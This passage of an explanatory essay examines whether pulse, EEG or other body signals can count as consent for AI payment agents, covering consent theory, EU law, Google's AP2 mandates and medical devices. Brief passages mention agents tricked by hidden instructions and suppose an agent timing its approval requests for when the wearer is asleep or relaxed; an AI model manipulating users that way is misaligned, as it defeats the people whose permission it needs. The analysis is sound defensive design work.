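The workplace ban doesn't cover someone who pays a builder from home. In that setting, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which imposes duties such as risk management and testing, and the business running the system must tell people it is in use. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions from biometric data, so a bank couldn't avoid these duties by claiming to measure only what the customer intended.

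## What makes a signal count as consent

Suppose the wearer has read the agent's proposal to pay the builder 4,000 euros, is happy with it and is under no pressure. The agent may still lack permission to pay, because wanting something to happen is different from allowing someone to do it. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about what turns wanting into allowing.

### A decision or an act

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of someone who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a friend's car. Taking the car would normally violate the friend's rights, but not if the friend consents. Philosophers agree on this but disagree about what the friend has to do to consent.

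On one account, consent is entirely a state of mind. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, argues that it requires no observable conduct, although the state of mind has no moral force if it results from something like duress or insanity. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, describes the state as waiving one's objection to an act. On this view, a nod or a signature is evidence of consent, but consent can exist without it.

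On the rival account, people consent by expressing themselves. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, holds that consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high the behaviour must communicate something to the other person. Owens (2011), in *The possibility of consent*, grounds consent in people's interest in having certain acts count as wronging them unless they declare otherwise. For example, a wearer may not care whether the builder is paid this week or next, but still care that nobody takes the money from their account without their say-so.

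Intuitions about hard cases don't settle the matter. Renzo imagines a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father doesn't want his son to become a thief, so he silently decides to let him have the money. Renzo thinks the father has consented, but admits that others will say he has only forgiven a theft. On Renzo's own view, which lies between the two accounts, full consent requires the right state of mind and a recipient who is sensitive to it. If the recipient isn't, the consent is defective, and the recipient may still owe an apology, compensation or an explanation.

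*The Case for Consent Pluralism* proposes that mental states and behaviour can each turn a prohibition into a permission, depending on the context. The designer of a payment agent doesn't have to decide whether consent is a mental state, a behaviour, or either, because a passive body signal doesn't count as consent under any of these views.

### What a reading could supply

If consent is a state of mind, a good enough brain decoder could in principle provide strong evidence of it. But the decoder would have to detect the right state, and defenders of this account disagree about which one. Hurd thinks that to consent is to intend that the other person do the act, while Alexander thinks it is to decide that one has no moral complaint about the act. The EEG decoders that researchers have tested on people respond to surprise, satisfaction or personal importance, none of which amounts to waiving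 an objection.

This account also doesn't justify acting on a guess. Bolinger explains in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* that the account's defenders separate what is permissible from what is blameworthy. If you take a friend's mug without good reason to think the friend agrees, you deserve blame even if the friend had secretly consented. An operator whose agent sent money because the wearer's pulse was calm would be reckless in the same way, even if the wearer happened to agree.

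If consent is a communicative act, a pulse doesn't count as consent on its own, because the wearer isn't telling anyone anything. A blush may reveal to a friend that you are embarrassed without your telling them. Likewise, a wristband can transmit information about the wearer all day without the wearer communicating anything to the bank.

Accurate readings could still reduce harm. Dougherty compares two sexual encounters that both lack consent on his view. In the first, two shy people both want sex but don't say so. In the second, a man has sex with a woman he knows is unwilling, which is far worse because it is also against her will. Similarly, an agent that pays without permission does less wrong if the wearer silently welcomed the payment than if the wearer had decided against it. A decoder that made unwelcome payments rarer would therefore be useful, even though its readings would not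 count as permission.

Bolinger gives the most practical reason why consent should require something observable. She imagines Arnold, who wants an operation he doesn't strictly need, and Beth, a conscientious surgeon. If Arnold's consent depended on a hidden attitude, even his signature couldn't assure Beth that she had permission, and she might reasonably refuse to operate. Consent would then fail to get Arnold the operation he wanted. Bolinger concludes that clear communication must be enough to give permission, even if the person privately didn't mean it.

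She adds that holding people to their signals is fair only under two conditions. People in the community must generally know that the behaviour signals consent, and anyone must be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden. A bank that treats a calm pulse as consent could meet the first condition by explaining its system, but not the second, because a wearer who wanted to withhold consent would have to become agitated on cue.

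The same theory helps decide who should pay for mistakes. In another of Bolinger's cases, a nurse hands a doctor a signed consent form and says he saw the patient sign it, but there has been a mix-up and the patient never agreed. The doctor has excellent evidence and isn't to blame for operating. But she still wrongs the patient and owes compensation, because the patient did nothing to cause the error. A bank that receives a valid LICET token for a payment the wearer didn't know about is in the same position as the doctor. If the wearer had carelessly pressed "approve", the wearer would share responsibility.

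### Arousal without willingness

Researchers have studied sexual arousal, one bodily signal of apparent willingness, for decades. They often measure it by tracking blood flow in the genitals with photoplethysmography, the technique smartwatches use at the wrist. They show people erotic films, record the response and ask how aroused they feel.

In *Agreement of self-reported and genital measures of sexual arousal* (2010), Meredith Chivers and colleagues combined 132 studies published between 1969 and 2007. The average correlation between genital measures and people's own reports of arousal was 0.66 for men and 0.26 for women. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, which here is about 44% for men and 7% for women. A later experiment, *Genital and Subjective Sexual Arousal in Androphilic Women and Gynephilic Men*, found a smaller gap between the sexes,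 with correlations of 0.57 for men and 0.43 for women. The two measures still shared only about 32% of their variation in men and 18% in women.

Researchers can be too quick to trust bodily signals over what people report. *Mining the Gaps* (Diamond, 2026) describes an example from research on sexual orientation. In 2005, one group found that many bisexual men had stronger physical responses to films of one sex, although the men reported similar arousal to both. The researchers suggested that bisexuality might not exist in men. A second study recruited men with a history of relationships with both sexes and found bisexual patterns of physical response.

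Diamond objects that both early studies treated the bodily measure as the correct one, when the two measures may record different things. An agent would make the same mistake if it discounted a wearer's "no" to spending their money because their body seemed to favour the payment.

Even a perfect measure of arousal would not measure consent. In a 2004 review of the evidence on sexual assault, Roy Levin and Willy van Berlo concluded that victims can become physically aroused by contact they don't want, so arousal doesn't show that they agreed to it. Researchers who study consent therefore ask people about it directly, and some measure the feeling of consent separately from its expression. For *Sexual Consent Across Diverse Behaviors and Contexts*, Willis and Smith (2021) surveyed 658 people in the UK and the US about 20 sexual behaviours and contexts. Women reported weaker feelings of consent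 than men for 12 of them and less active communication for 7, so a difference in willingness did not always appear as a difference in what people said or did.

In 2021 Jane Im and colleagues applied to social media the standard of affirmative consent, under which not saying no doesn't count as saying yes. They proposed that online consent should be voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. With the last requirement, they were concerned about burdens that make people give in when they would rather refuse. A passive signal doesn't meet it just by making agreement effortless, because the user can't refuse unless the system offers some other way to do so.

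### When silence counts

Silence takes no effort either, but it sometimes expresses consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) accepts that people can consent tacitly in some settings, though he rejects the argument, made by some philosophers following John Locke, that people consent to a government merely by living under it. In his example, the chairman of a company board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. The members all stay silent, and by doing so they consent to the change.

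He gives five conditions for reading silence this way. The table applies them to a wearer sitting on the sofa with a calm pulse when the agent decides to pay the builder.

| Simmons's condition | At the board meeting | On the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows that the situation calls for consent | The members hear the question | Fails, because the agent shows the wearer nothing |
| There is a reasonable time to object, and the person knows how | The chairman pauses, and anyone can speak | Fails, because nobody invites an objection |
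| The person knows when that time ends | The chairman moves on | Fails, because the wearer doesn't know it has begun |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | A member says "I object" | Fails, because the wearer would have to change their pulse |
| Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences | The chairman may be annoyed | Probably holds |

Simmons illustrates the fourth condition with a board whose traditions allow members to object only by performing a perfect back handspring. Silence at that board would not indicate consent, since most members couldn't object if they wanted to. Users who can object only by producing a burst of alarm at the right moment face a similar difficulty.

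The fifth condition depends on what happens after a refusal. Most wearers could refuse one payment without serious harm. But if the bank froze the account whenever someone refused, fear of losing access might explain the wearer's silence. Dougherty proposes in *Why does duress undermine consent?* that a penalty for refusing generally invalidates consent when the person has a legitimate complaint about how the penalty affects their incentives. A customer could fairly complain about the frozen account. It is less clear that they could fairly complain if their builder stopped work until they paid a bill that was due.

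A designer could satisfy all five conditions. Suppose the agent messages the wearer at noon to say it will pay the builder at six unless the wearer presses "stop". The wearer reads the message, understands it and does nothing. On Simmons's account, this could well be consent. But the silence would be meaningful because of the message and the unused button, and the pulse would add only some evidence that the wearer was awake.

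Simmons also separates signs of consent from acts that merely imply it. Someone who argues at length that only an idiot would refuse an offer has shown that they would probably accept it if asked, but hasn't yet accepted. Similarly, a very accurate passive decoder could establish that the wearer would probably approve the builder's bill if asked, but not that they have approved it. That would be a good reason for the agent to ask, since it could expect a quick yes.

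### Agreeing in advance that a signal means yes

Defenders of body signals have a strong reply, which is that people can make almost anything mean yes by agreeing on it beforehand. A raised hand at an auction means "I will pay 300 euros" only by convention. Simmons grants that nearly any act can express consent given the right conventions, and he drops his five conditions when a person has confirmed that their silence is meant as consent. Bolinger allows two people to set up private signals, as when partners in sadomasochistic sex agree that "stop" doesn't mean stop and that a chosen safe word does. On this reasoning, the wearer and the bank could agree that a calm pulse means yes.

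An agreement to treat a signal as consent works if the wearer can give or withhold the signal at the time, knowing what it will do. They could choose any signal they control, such as a double press, a pinch after the wristband buzzes, or an imagined keyword that an implant can detect.

People can't control an involuntary signal, and signing an agreement to treat it as consent doesn't change that. Suppose a wearer agrees that a calm pulse will count as approval, and their pulse is calm at 80% of the agent's payment requests, whether or not they want the payment. On average, the agent would make eight of every ten payments the wearer would have refused.

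The defender can correctly answer that the wearer exercised control when they signed, but this places the consent at the moment of signing. If someone tells a neighbour, "Take my car on any day it rains," the permission comes from what the owner said, and the rain only satisfies its condition. "Pay bills of up to 5,000 euros when my pulse is calm" works in the same way. It may be a valid, if peculiar, permission. To check a payment made under it, a bank would need to know what the wearer understood and allowed when they signed, and whether they have since changed their mind. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* similarly distinguishes the mandate that gives an agent its authority, which the user can revoke, from the user's state, which the agent can only estimate.

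The two descriptions lead to different results if the builder abandons the job and the wearer calmly decides not to pay but hasn't yet told the agent. If a calm pulse counted as new consent, the wearer would be approving the payment while deciding against it, which is absurd. If the pulse only meets a condition of an earlier permission, the wearer and the bank can reasonably argue about whether that permission covered unfinished work.

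In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich argue that for consent to be valid, a person must understand that they are consenting, what they are consenting to, and how to refuse. An agreement signed in January could explain all this for a well-defined class of payments, but it could not describe a particular invoice that arrives in June. If an agent treated the wearer's pulse in June as approval of that invoice, the wearer would still not have been told what they were approving.

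Conventions built on deliberate movements can fail too. Bolinger considers how much avoiding a signal would burden a person over their whole life. If any pinch at any time could approve a payment, the wearer would have to stop pinching things, which would make cooking and sewing difficult. A pinch that counts only in the ten seconds after a buzz is easy to avoid. She adds that when errors are serious and mostly harm the person giving consent, others can't rely on a weak signal if a much stronger one is easy to get. Relying on a blink would therefore be hard to justify if the wristband could ask for a double press.

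Some signals can count as consent in one situation but not in another. People usually breathe without thinking about it, but they can also breathe on purpose. Three slow breaths could mean yes if someone takes them in answer to a question, but not if they are just watching television, even though the same sensor records both.

### Answers from patients who cannot move

A brain signal can also meet these requirements. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of 54 patients with severe brain injuries, whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative or minimally conscious. The researchers asked each patient, while in a brain scanner, to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through familiar streets or rooms at home. The two tasks activate different parts of the brain. Five patients produced the right patterns on request.

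With one of the five, the researchers then tried a conversation:

1. They told him which kind of imagery meant yes and which meant no.
2. They asked a simple question about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander.
3. They said the neutral word "answer", so that the cue itself didn't suggest either activity.
4. They compared his brain activity with the patterns from the earlier scans.

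He gave the correct answer to five of six questions. On the sixth, the scan showed almost no activity in the relevant areas, so there was no answer to read. Someone guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

The method works better because imagining tennis has nothing to do with saying yes. The question alone would not produce that pattern of activity in the patient's brain. He had to remember the code, choose an answer and keep up the imagery long enough for it to register. The researchers would have learned much less from a decoder that detected pleasure at his father's name.

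Such patients may not be very rare. A 2024 study in the same journal tested 241 people who showed no visible response to instructions and found that 60 of them (25%) could follow instructions during a brain scan or EEG.

It is harder to say whether their answers could count as consent, for example to stopping treatment. To judge whether a patient can make a decision, doctors usually check that the patient can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason about the options and express a choice. The scanner gives patients a way to express a choice, and yes-or-no questions can test understanding, but the answers reveal little about a patient's reasons. A missing answer is ambiguous, since the patient may be asleep, confused, unable to do the task or unwilling to reply.

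Andrew Peterson, Adrian Owen and other researchers argued in 2013 that doctors could, in principle, adapt existing tests of decision-making capacity for these patients. Sceptics doubt that a few yes-or-no answers could justify an irreversible decision about someone with a serious brain injury. Both positions allow that a patient needs much less capacity to answer "Are you in pain?" than "Should we stop treating you?", and doctors can act on an answer about pain with little risk. Repeating a question on another day, with the meanings of tennis and walking swapped, would guard against some errors.

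Paying a builder is less serious than ending treatment, but a bank would still need evidence that the patient understood the bill. The scans are the best evidence for accepting a brain signal as an answer, because someone first asked a question and explained how to say no.

### What European law counts as a yes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the most detailed legal rules on digital consent. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The GDPR governs the use of personal data rather than payments, so it doesn't determine whether the builder gets his money.

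The EU's Court of Justice applied this standard in its *Planet49* ruling of October 2019. A German company ran an online lottery whose entry form had a pre-ticked box allowing advertising cookies. The court held that a user who leaves such a box ticked has not consented, because nobody could tell whether the user had read the accompanying text or even noticed the box. A calm pulse is weaker evidence than the ticked box, because a user who noticed the box could have unticked it.

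The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepts some physical movements as consent in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Swiping a bar, waving at a smart camera or turning a phone in a figure of eight can each count, provided that the person has clear information that the movement signifies agreement to a specific request. Scrolling through a page never counts, because it is hard to distinguish from whatever else the user is doing. A wristband gesture in answer to a prompt is similar to the movements the EDPB accepts. A pulse is much harder than scrolling to identify as agreement, because the heart beats whatever the person is doing.

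The guidelines also address the complaint that requests for consent are tiresome, which they call "click fatigue". Under the guidelines, companies that ask for consent should find ways to deal with this fatigue, but a request may have to interrupt people to some extent to work. These rules don't let a company infer the answers of users who are tired of being asked.

Payment law leaves more room for private agreements. Under the EU's current payments directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form that the payer and the bank agreed. They could therefore agree that a double press or a muscle gesture counts as consent. Accepting the wearer's pulse would be much riskier for the bank, because if the customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank's record that someone used the payment device isn't necessarily enough to prove otherwise. The separate rule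 that remote payers must be aware of the amount and the payee would still apply.

### Consent to being measured

Collecting a wearer's pulse requires its own legal basis, separate from any consent an agent might infer from it. The GDPR gives special protection to health data and to biometric data that a company uses to identify people. A company that wants to use such data to approve payments would usually need the wearer's explicit consent, which the EDPB describes as an express statement, and must obtain it before collection starts. The company therefore can't treat pulse readings as consent to their own collection, so even a system designed to eliminate prompts must first ask the wearer for permission.

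Consent to one use doesn't extend to others. The EDPB gives the example of a cable company whose customers let it study their viewing habits to recommend films. If the company later wants to let advertisers target those customers, it must ask again. Similarly, someone who let a watch record their pulse to track sleep hasn't agreed to let a bank use that data to release money.

Several US states have passed laws on neural data, which is information obtained by measuring the nervous system. The laws differ in what they cover and what they require of companies.

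| State | In force since | What the law covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral nervous system, if the data serves to identify someone | Consent before use |
| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral nervous system, but not inferences from non-neural data | Customers can limit some uses |
| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral nervous system, but not physical effects such as breathing rate | Express consent |
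| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central nervous system only | Consent before use |

These definitions fit some proposals for agents better than others. An EEG headset that infers agreement falls under Connecticut's law. In Colorado, it might fall outside the neural-data rules if the company used the signal only to infer agreement and never to identify the wearer. A wristband that reads the pulse measures blood flow, so it is probably outside all four definitions, even if its maker advertises that it reveals the wearer's state of mind. Muscle sensors are harder to classify because they measure muscle activity, but nerves trigger that activity.

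Other laws fill part of the gap. For example, Washington State's 2023 law on consumer health data covers vital signs. But a company that sold one approval system across the US would have different duties depending on where the wearer lived and which sensor they used, even though it drew the same inference about them.

A wearer who agrees to EEG collection has agreed only to that. None of the four neural-data laws makes the resulting brain signal count as permission for anything else, so the agent still needs permission to pay the builder.

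### People who never agreed to anything

A system that watches for one person's signals often picks up other people's. A wristband measures someone else only if they put it on, but cameras and microphones capture bystanders all the time. Smart glasses or a laptop that reads the user's pulse from their face may also record a visitor's. Even a system designed to recognize its user generally has to measure other people to rule them out.

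The EDPB considered a similar problem in its 2019 guidelines on video devices, using the example of a hotel that wants its cameras to recognise important guests. Those guests have all explicitly agreed to facial recognition, but the cameras must scan every face in the lobby to find them. The EDPB concluded that this is unlawful unless all the other guests have consented too.

The GDPR exempts people's purely personal activities, so the wearer may be free to film a visitor at home, such as a builder giving a quote. A bank or technology company that analyses the recording for its own purposes can't rely on that exemption. The wearer also can't consent on behalf of the builder, who may not want the wearer's bank to know his heart rate when he gave the price.

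## Standing permission, withdrawal and signals that can stop an agent

A wearer who signs "pay the builder up to 4,000 euros when the bill arrives" gives permission before any payment is due. The agent might then use a body signal on the day only to decide when to pay or whether to hold back.

| What the signal does | Example | Result of a false signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gives permission | The wearer pinches twice in answer to the bill on the screen | The agent pays without permission |
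| Triggers a permitted action | The agent pays when the wearer next puts on the wristband, as instructed | The agent pays at the wrong time, within the agreed limits |
| Suspends permission | The band comes off, and the agent holds the payment until the wearer enters a code | The payment is late |
| Ends permission | The wearer makes a "cancel" gesture | The wearer has to sign again |

Giving permission requires a deliberate act, because the signal has to express a decision. Withdrawing it also requires one, because an agent that cancelled a signed instruction whenever the wearer's pulse jumped would be overruling the wearer. Involuntary signals are better suited to triggering or suspending actions the wearer has already authorized.

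### What the person signs

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, records standing permissions as mandates. A mandate is a signed record of what a person has allowed an agent to do and within what limits. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means, and goes to the buyer's wallet, the card network and the payment processor.

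Version 0.1 of AP2 left full support for absent buyers to later versions. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, lets an agent buy something while the person is away, such as tickets that sell out within minutes. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, such a purchase runs as follows:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates that list the conditions for a purchase.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the person those conditions.
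3. The person authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and approves. The trusted surface signs the mandates, which include the agent's public key.
4. The person leaves. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the shop signs a description of the basket.
5. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own key.
6. The shop and the wallet check both sets of signatures and test the purchase against every condition that applies to it. If any test fails, they refuse.

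If the person is present, they see the final basket and approve the closed mandates themselves. In one permitted variant, the signing key belongs to the company that provides the agent, so the shop relies on that company's assurance that the person approved.

The conditions can limit the price, the total budget, the payees, the products, the payment method, the dates and how often the agent may buy. In the documentation's main example, a person lets an agent buy one pair of gold trainers from one shop for up to $200 within an hour, and the agent finds them for $199. The documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum price in cents, but one example reads "100.50", and the budget appears to be in whole dollars. Two companies could therefore interpret the same limit as amounts that differ by a factor of 100.

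These limits matter because AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop attackers from hiding instructions in what an agent reads, and that any agent could be an attacker. A tricked agent could buy the trainers at a bad price, but couldn't use that mandate to buy a laptop. A mandate to pay the builder could set a maximum amount, a payee and a deadline. None of the predefined conditions covers whether the tiles are up, so a wearer who decided to withhold the money would have to withdraw the permission.

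### Where a pulse could fit in a mandate

One of AP2's principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". Its designers were thinking of guesses by language models, but inferring permission from a pulse would also conflict with the principle.

A body signal could still enter a payment mandate through the optional field for risk data, which the trusted surface collects when it creates the mandate. This data could include a match between the signer's pulse and a stored pattern, which would add a little evidence about who signed. The reading may be days old by the time the agent buys something.

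Developers can also define new conditions, provided they specify how to test them. A wearer could add "only while my watch is unlocked on my wrist", and the wallet would test this with a signed message from the watch. Every condition has to pass, and a company must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed, so an extra condition can only restrict the agent further. A false reading might let through a purchase the wearer wanted to block, but the purchase would still have to meet the other limits.

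This protection weakens if the wearer loosens the other limits in exchange. Under a mandate for any shop and any amount "while I'm calm", whether a payment went through would again depend on the wearer's pulse.

### Standards still in draft

Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. In April the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on how people delegate tasks to agents, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. A separate payments group, chaired by Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications based on AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a framework Mastercard created with Google. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how companies communicate a permission and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it afterwards.

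In September 2026, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* that the industry must still establish open standards for delegated transactions.

EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, is working on standing permissions. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend up to $300 a month on groceries. Three purchases might stay within the limit and a fourth exceed it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. So someone has to keep a running total that every company involved can check.

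EMVCo's draft framework of 1 September proposes shared "Intent Services" for this, which would let companies register a customer's permission, look it up and update its status. EMVCo took comments on the draft until 30 September. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the draft as far from final rules, and in October PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) still described it as under development.

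### Devices that act on the body's signals

Medicine offers the best evidence that a machine can safely act on a continuous signal without asking each time. An automated insulin system reads the wearer's glucose every few minutes and adjusts a pump. Sue Brown and colleagues published a six-month trial of such a system in 2019, involving 168 people with type 1 diabetes. The share of time that glucose was in the healthy range rose from 61% to 71% among people using the system and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. The wearer agrees to this treatment beforehand, and the pump's software limits the dose.

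An implanted defibrillator acts on much less notice. It monitors the heart and gives a shock if it detects a rhythm that could kill within minutes. In the MADIT II trial, 83 of 719 patients with a defibrillator (11.5%) received at least one shock for a rhythm that didn't need it. Such shocks accounted for 184 of the 590 shock episodes. Patients accept this because the device saves lives. About 14% of the patients with a defibrillator died during the trial, compared with about 20% of those without.

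A longer wait can prevent many of these errors. A later trial, MADIT-RIT, tested defibrillators that waited 60 seconds instead of 2.5 before treating a heart rate of 170 to 199. The share of patients who received inappropriate shocks or milder pacing pulses fell from 20% to 5%, without an increase in deaths. The devices still reacted faster to more dangerous heart rates.

Some people with epilepsy have an implant that stimulates the brain when it detects abnormal activity. It may do so hundreds of times a day, mostly for activity that would never have become a seizure. These false alarms matter little because the pulses are brief and patients rarely feel them.

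These devices measure the condition they treat. Insulin is meant to lower glucose, and the shock is meant to end a dangerous heart rhythm, but a pulse has no such connection with a builder's bill. Each device also has one purpose, which the patient almost always shares, and clinical trials have measured how often it helps and harms. A purchasing agent with access to a bank account could buy thousands of different things, and whether the wearer wants any of them depends on facts outside the body.

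### Phones that call for help

Recent iPhones can detect a severe car crash from sudden changes in motion, sound and air pressure. The phone sounds an alarm and calls the emergency services after about 20 seconds unless the owner cancels. In the winter of 2022–23, skiers' falls and hard stops set off the feature, and people in thick clothing didn't notice the alarm. A fire department in Nagano, Japan, received 919 emergency calls between mid-December and late January, and 134 of them (about 15%) were false alarms, mainly from skiers' phones. Apple adjusted the software that winter.

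Google's Pixel Watch 3 has a similar feature that detects a lost pulse. In *Nature* in 2025, its developers reported one unintended emergency call for about every 22 years of use. When they simulated cardiac arrest by stopping blood flow to volunteers' arms, the watch detected about 67% of cases. The developers evidently accepted missing some real emergencies to avoid overwhelming call centres with false alarms.

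A countdown works well after an apparent crash because someone who doesn't answer a loud alarm is more likely to be unconscious, and so to need help. But if an agent announces that it will pay the builder in 20 seconds, the wearer may be silent only because they're in the shower. That silence wouldn't meet Simmons's conditions for consent, and it doesn't make the payment more urgent.

Permission also matters less in an emergency. Apple turns crash detection on by default, so many owners never actively agreed to it. Doctors may treat an unconscious person on the assumption that the person would want to live. The same assumption supports calling for help, but it doesn't support buying headphones for that person.

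### Why weak evidence can justify stopping

The case for using body signals as brakes runs as follows:

1. If the agent stops when the wearer wanted the payment, the wearer usually loses only some time.
2. If the agent pays when the wearer didn't want it to, the money may be gone for good.
3. The agent needs permission to pay but not to wait.
4. So a signal that is too weak to justify paying may still justify a pause.

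Suppose an unnecessary pause costs the wearer the equivalent of 10 euros in delay and bother, and an unwanted payment costs 4,000 euros. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the payment is unwanted exceeds 10 in 4,010, or about 0.25%.

Under a well-written mandate, perhaps one payment in 1,000 is unwanted. If a signal of alarm is five times as likely when the wearer objects to a payment as when they don't, detecting that signal raises the chance that the payment is unwanted to about one in 200. That is enough to justify a pause, even though about 199 of every 200 such pauses would be unnecessary.

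An agent needs much stronger evidence from a signal to pay without asking. If there is no mandate and the wearer objects to 5% of proposed payments, the signal would have to lower the chance of an objection to 0.25%. To do that, it would need to be about 21 times as likely when the wearer wants the payment as when they don't. The ratio was only about two for both the EEG decoder of "agreement" and the taps in Yan's experiment, but a tap also gives permission, so the agent doesn't have to rely on it only as evidence.

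An error-related potential or a sign of fear could therefore be reason enough to pause a payment.

The weak point is the assumption that frequent pauses are only a minor burden. *ZEBRA* describes a hospital that tried sensors to log staff out when they walked away. The sensors sometimes logged people out while they were still working, and the staff covered one with an empty cup. If users disable an agent's stop signal in the same way, it no longer protects them. If the agent asks for a tap after every pause, frequent false alarms will also make users tap out of fatigue again, which the signal was supposed to prevent.

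### When stopping does the damage

Waiting can cause harm, and an agent that has accepted a task may have a duty to finish it. Suppose the wearer's home insurance lapses at midnight unless the agent pays 300 euros, and the expected cost of being uninsured is 2,000 euros. By the same calculation, the agent should pause only if the chance that the wearer objects exceeds 2,000 in 2,300, or about 87%, which is far higher than a racing pulse could establish.

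Stopping halfway can also be worse than finishing or never starting. For example, an agent moving a company's customer records might be stopped after it has deleted the old copy but before it has completed the new one. Designers therefore need to decide in advance what "stop" means at each stage. Sometimes it should mean finishing the current step or undoing the last one.

A stop triggered by a biometric signal can be given a time limit, as in some insulin pumps. In a trial that Richard Bergenstal and colleagues published in 2013, pumps stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell too low, unless the wearer intervened. Night-time episodes of low glucose became about 32% less frequent, and average long-term glucose didn't worsen. The time limit matters because going without insulin for too long can cause a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

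False stop signals can do serious harm too. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors could give falsely low readings, which might lead people to skip insulin or eat too much sugar. The company had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths that might be linked to the fault.

The harm from each error therefore matters, not whether the machine acts or waits. The epilepsy implant may act on weak evidence because a needless pulse does almost no harm. A defibrillator can't wait for strong evidence of a deadly rhythm, because the patient would die first. Most purchases can wait an hour, so the argument for pausing is stronger for them than for many medical treatments.

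### Locking when the band comes off

The simplest way to stop an agent is with a lock like the Apple Watch's, which requires the passcode again once the watch has left the wrist. If the lock works, the person wearing the watch is the one who put it on. The watch doesn't have to recognise anyone's pulse, so the high error rates of pulse recognition don't apply.

Wearables sometimes lock by mistake. When the Apple Watch came out in 2015, it kept locking for some owners with dark wrist tattoos because the ink blocked the light from its sensor. A loose strap or cold skin can also interrupt a pulse reading. The same people get these errors repeatedly, so they need another way to keep the device unlocked.

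A designer also has to decide what else the lock should stop. When the wearer takes off the band, the bank can no longer rely on it to identify them, so it should refuse new approvals from the band. But taking it off doesn't mean the wearer has changed their mind. If removing the band cancelled every mandate, the agent would lose its permission to pay the builder whenever the wearer took the band off to shower. A payment the wearer signed for on Monday could go ahead on Friday with the band on its charger, unless the mandate requires the wearer to be wearing it.

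### A bracelet that logged people out

Locking on removal doesn't help if the wearer walks away from a computer with the bracelet still on. ZEBRA, which Mare and colleagues presented in 2014, tackled this problem for hospitals, where staff often leave shared computers logged in. The user wore a bracelet with motion sensors on the wrist of the hand that held the mouse. The computer classified input as typing, scrolling or moving between keyboard and mouse, and compared this with the wrist's movements. If the two stopped matching, the computer logged the user out, because someone else was probably at the keyboard.

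Mare and colleagues reported that ZEBRA verified the correct user with 85% accuracy and detected every intruder within 11 seconds. A more lenient setting verified 90% of users but took up to 50 seconds to detect all intruders.

Their test intruders tried to copy everything the victim did at another computer. *Pitfalls in Designing Zero-Effort Deauthentication* (Huhta, Shrestha and colleagues, 2017) details a smarter attack, which other researchers presented at the NDSS security conference in 2016. ZEBRA checked the bracelet's movements only when someone used the computer. An intruder could therefore watch the victim at a nearby machine and press keys only when the victim typed, so that ZEBRA ignored the other movements that would have exposed the intruder.

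The researchers built their own version of ZEBRA and recorded 20 people filling in web forms. Intruders who tried to copy everything were all logged out, most within about two minutes. Among those who copied only typing, 40% stayed logged in for the full ten minutes under the strict setting, and 45% did when the system allowed one failed check. Some succeeded just by listening to the victim's keyboard from behind a partition. Two experienced members of the research team played the intruders, and the rebuilt system was more lenient than the original, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere, but the design flaw would remain.

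An agent could exploit the same flaw. LICET's server records signals from the wearer's body when the agent makes a request, so the agent chooses when the recording happens. If it could also see the wearer's pulse, it could wait until the wearer was asleep or relaxed and then ask. Huhta and colleagues propose that ZEBRA also monitor the bracelet when nobody is using the computer, so that it would notice the wearer typing elsewhere. Similarly, a system meant to stop an agent should run all the time, on hardware the agent can't control.

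### How fast a withdrawal has to travel

A withdrawal has to arrive before the agent's next irreversible step. A bank transfer can leave very little time for this, since an instant euro payment must reach the recipient within ten seconds. Under the EU's current payments directive, a payer can generally withdraw consent only until the bank has received the order. If the wearer has scheduled the builder's payment for Friday, they can cancel it until the end of the previous business day.

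The number of unwanted actions an agent takes after a user withdraws permission depends on how often someone checks that the permission is still valid. Suppose an agent makes two payments a minute with a credential that lasts an hour, and no bank or shop checks again in that time. If the user withdrew permission at a random moment, the credential would stay valid for another 30 minutes on average, long enough for 60 payments. A five-minute credential would allow about five on average. If the bank checked before every payment, only a payment already in progress could still go through.

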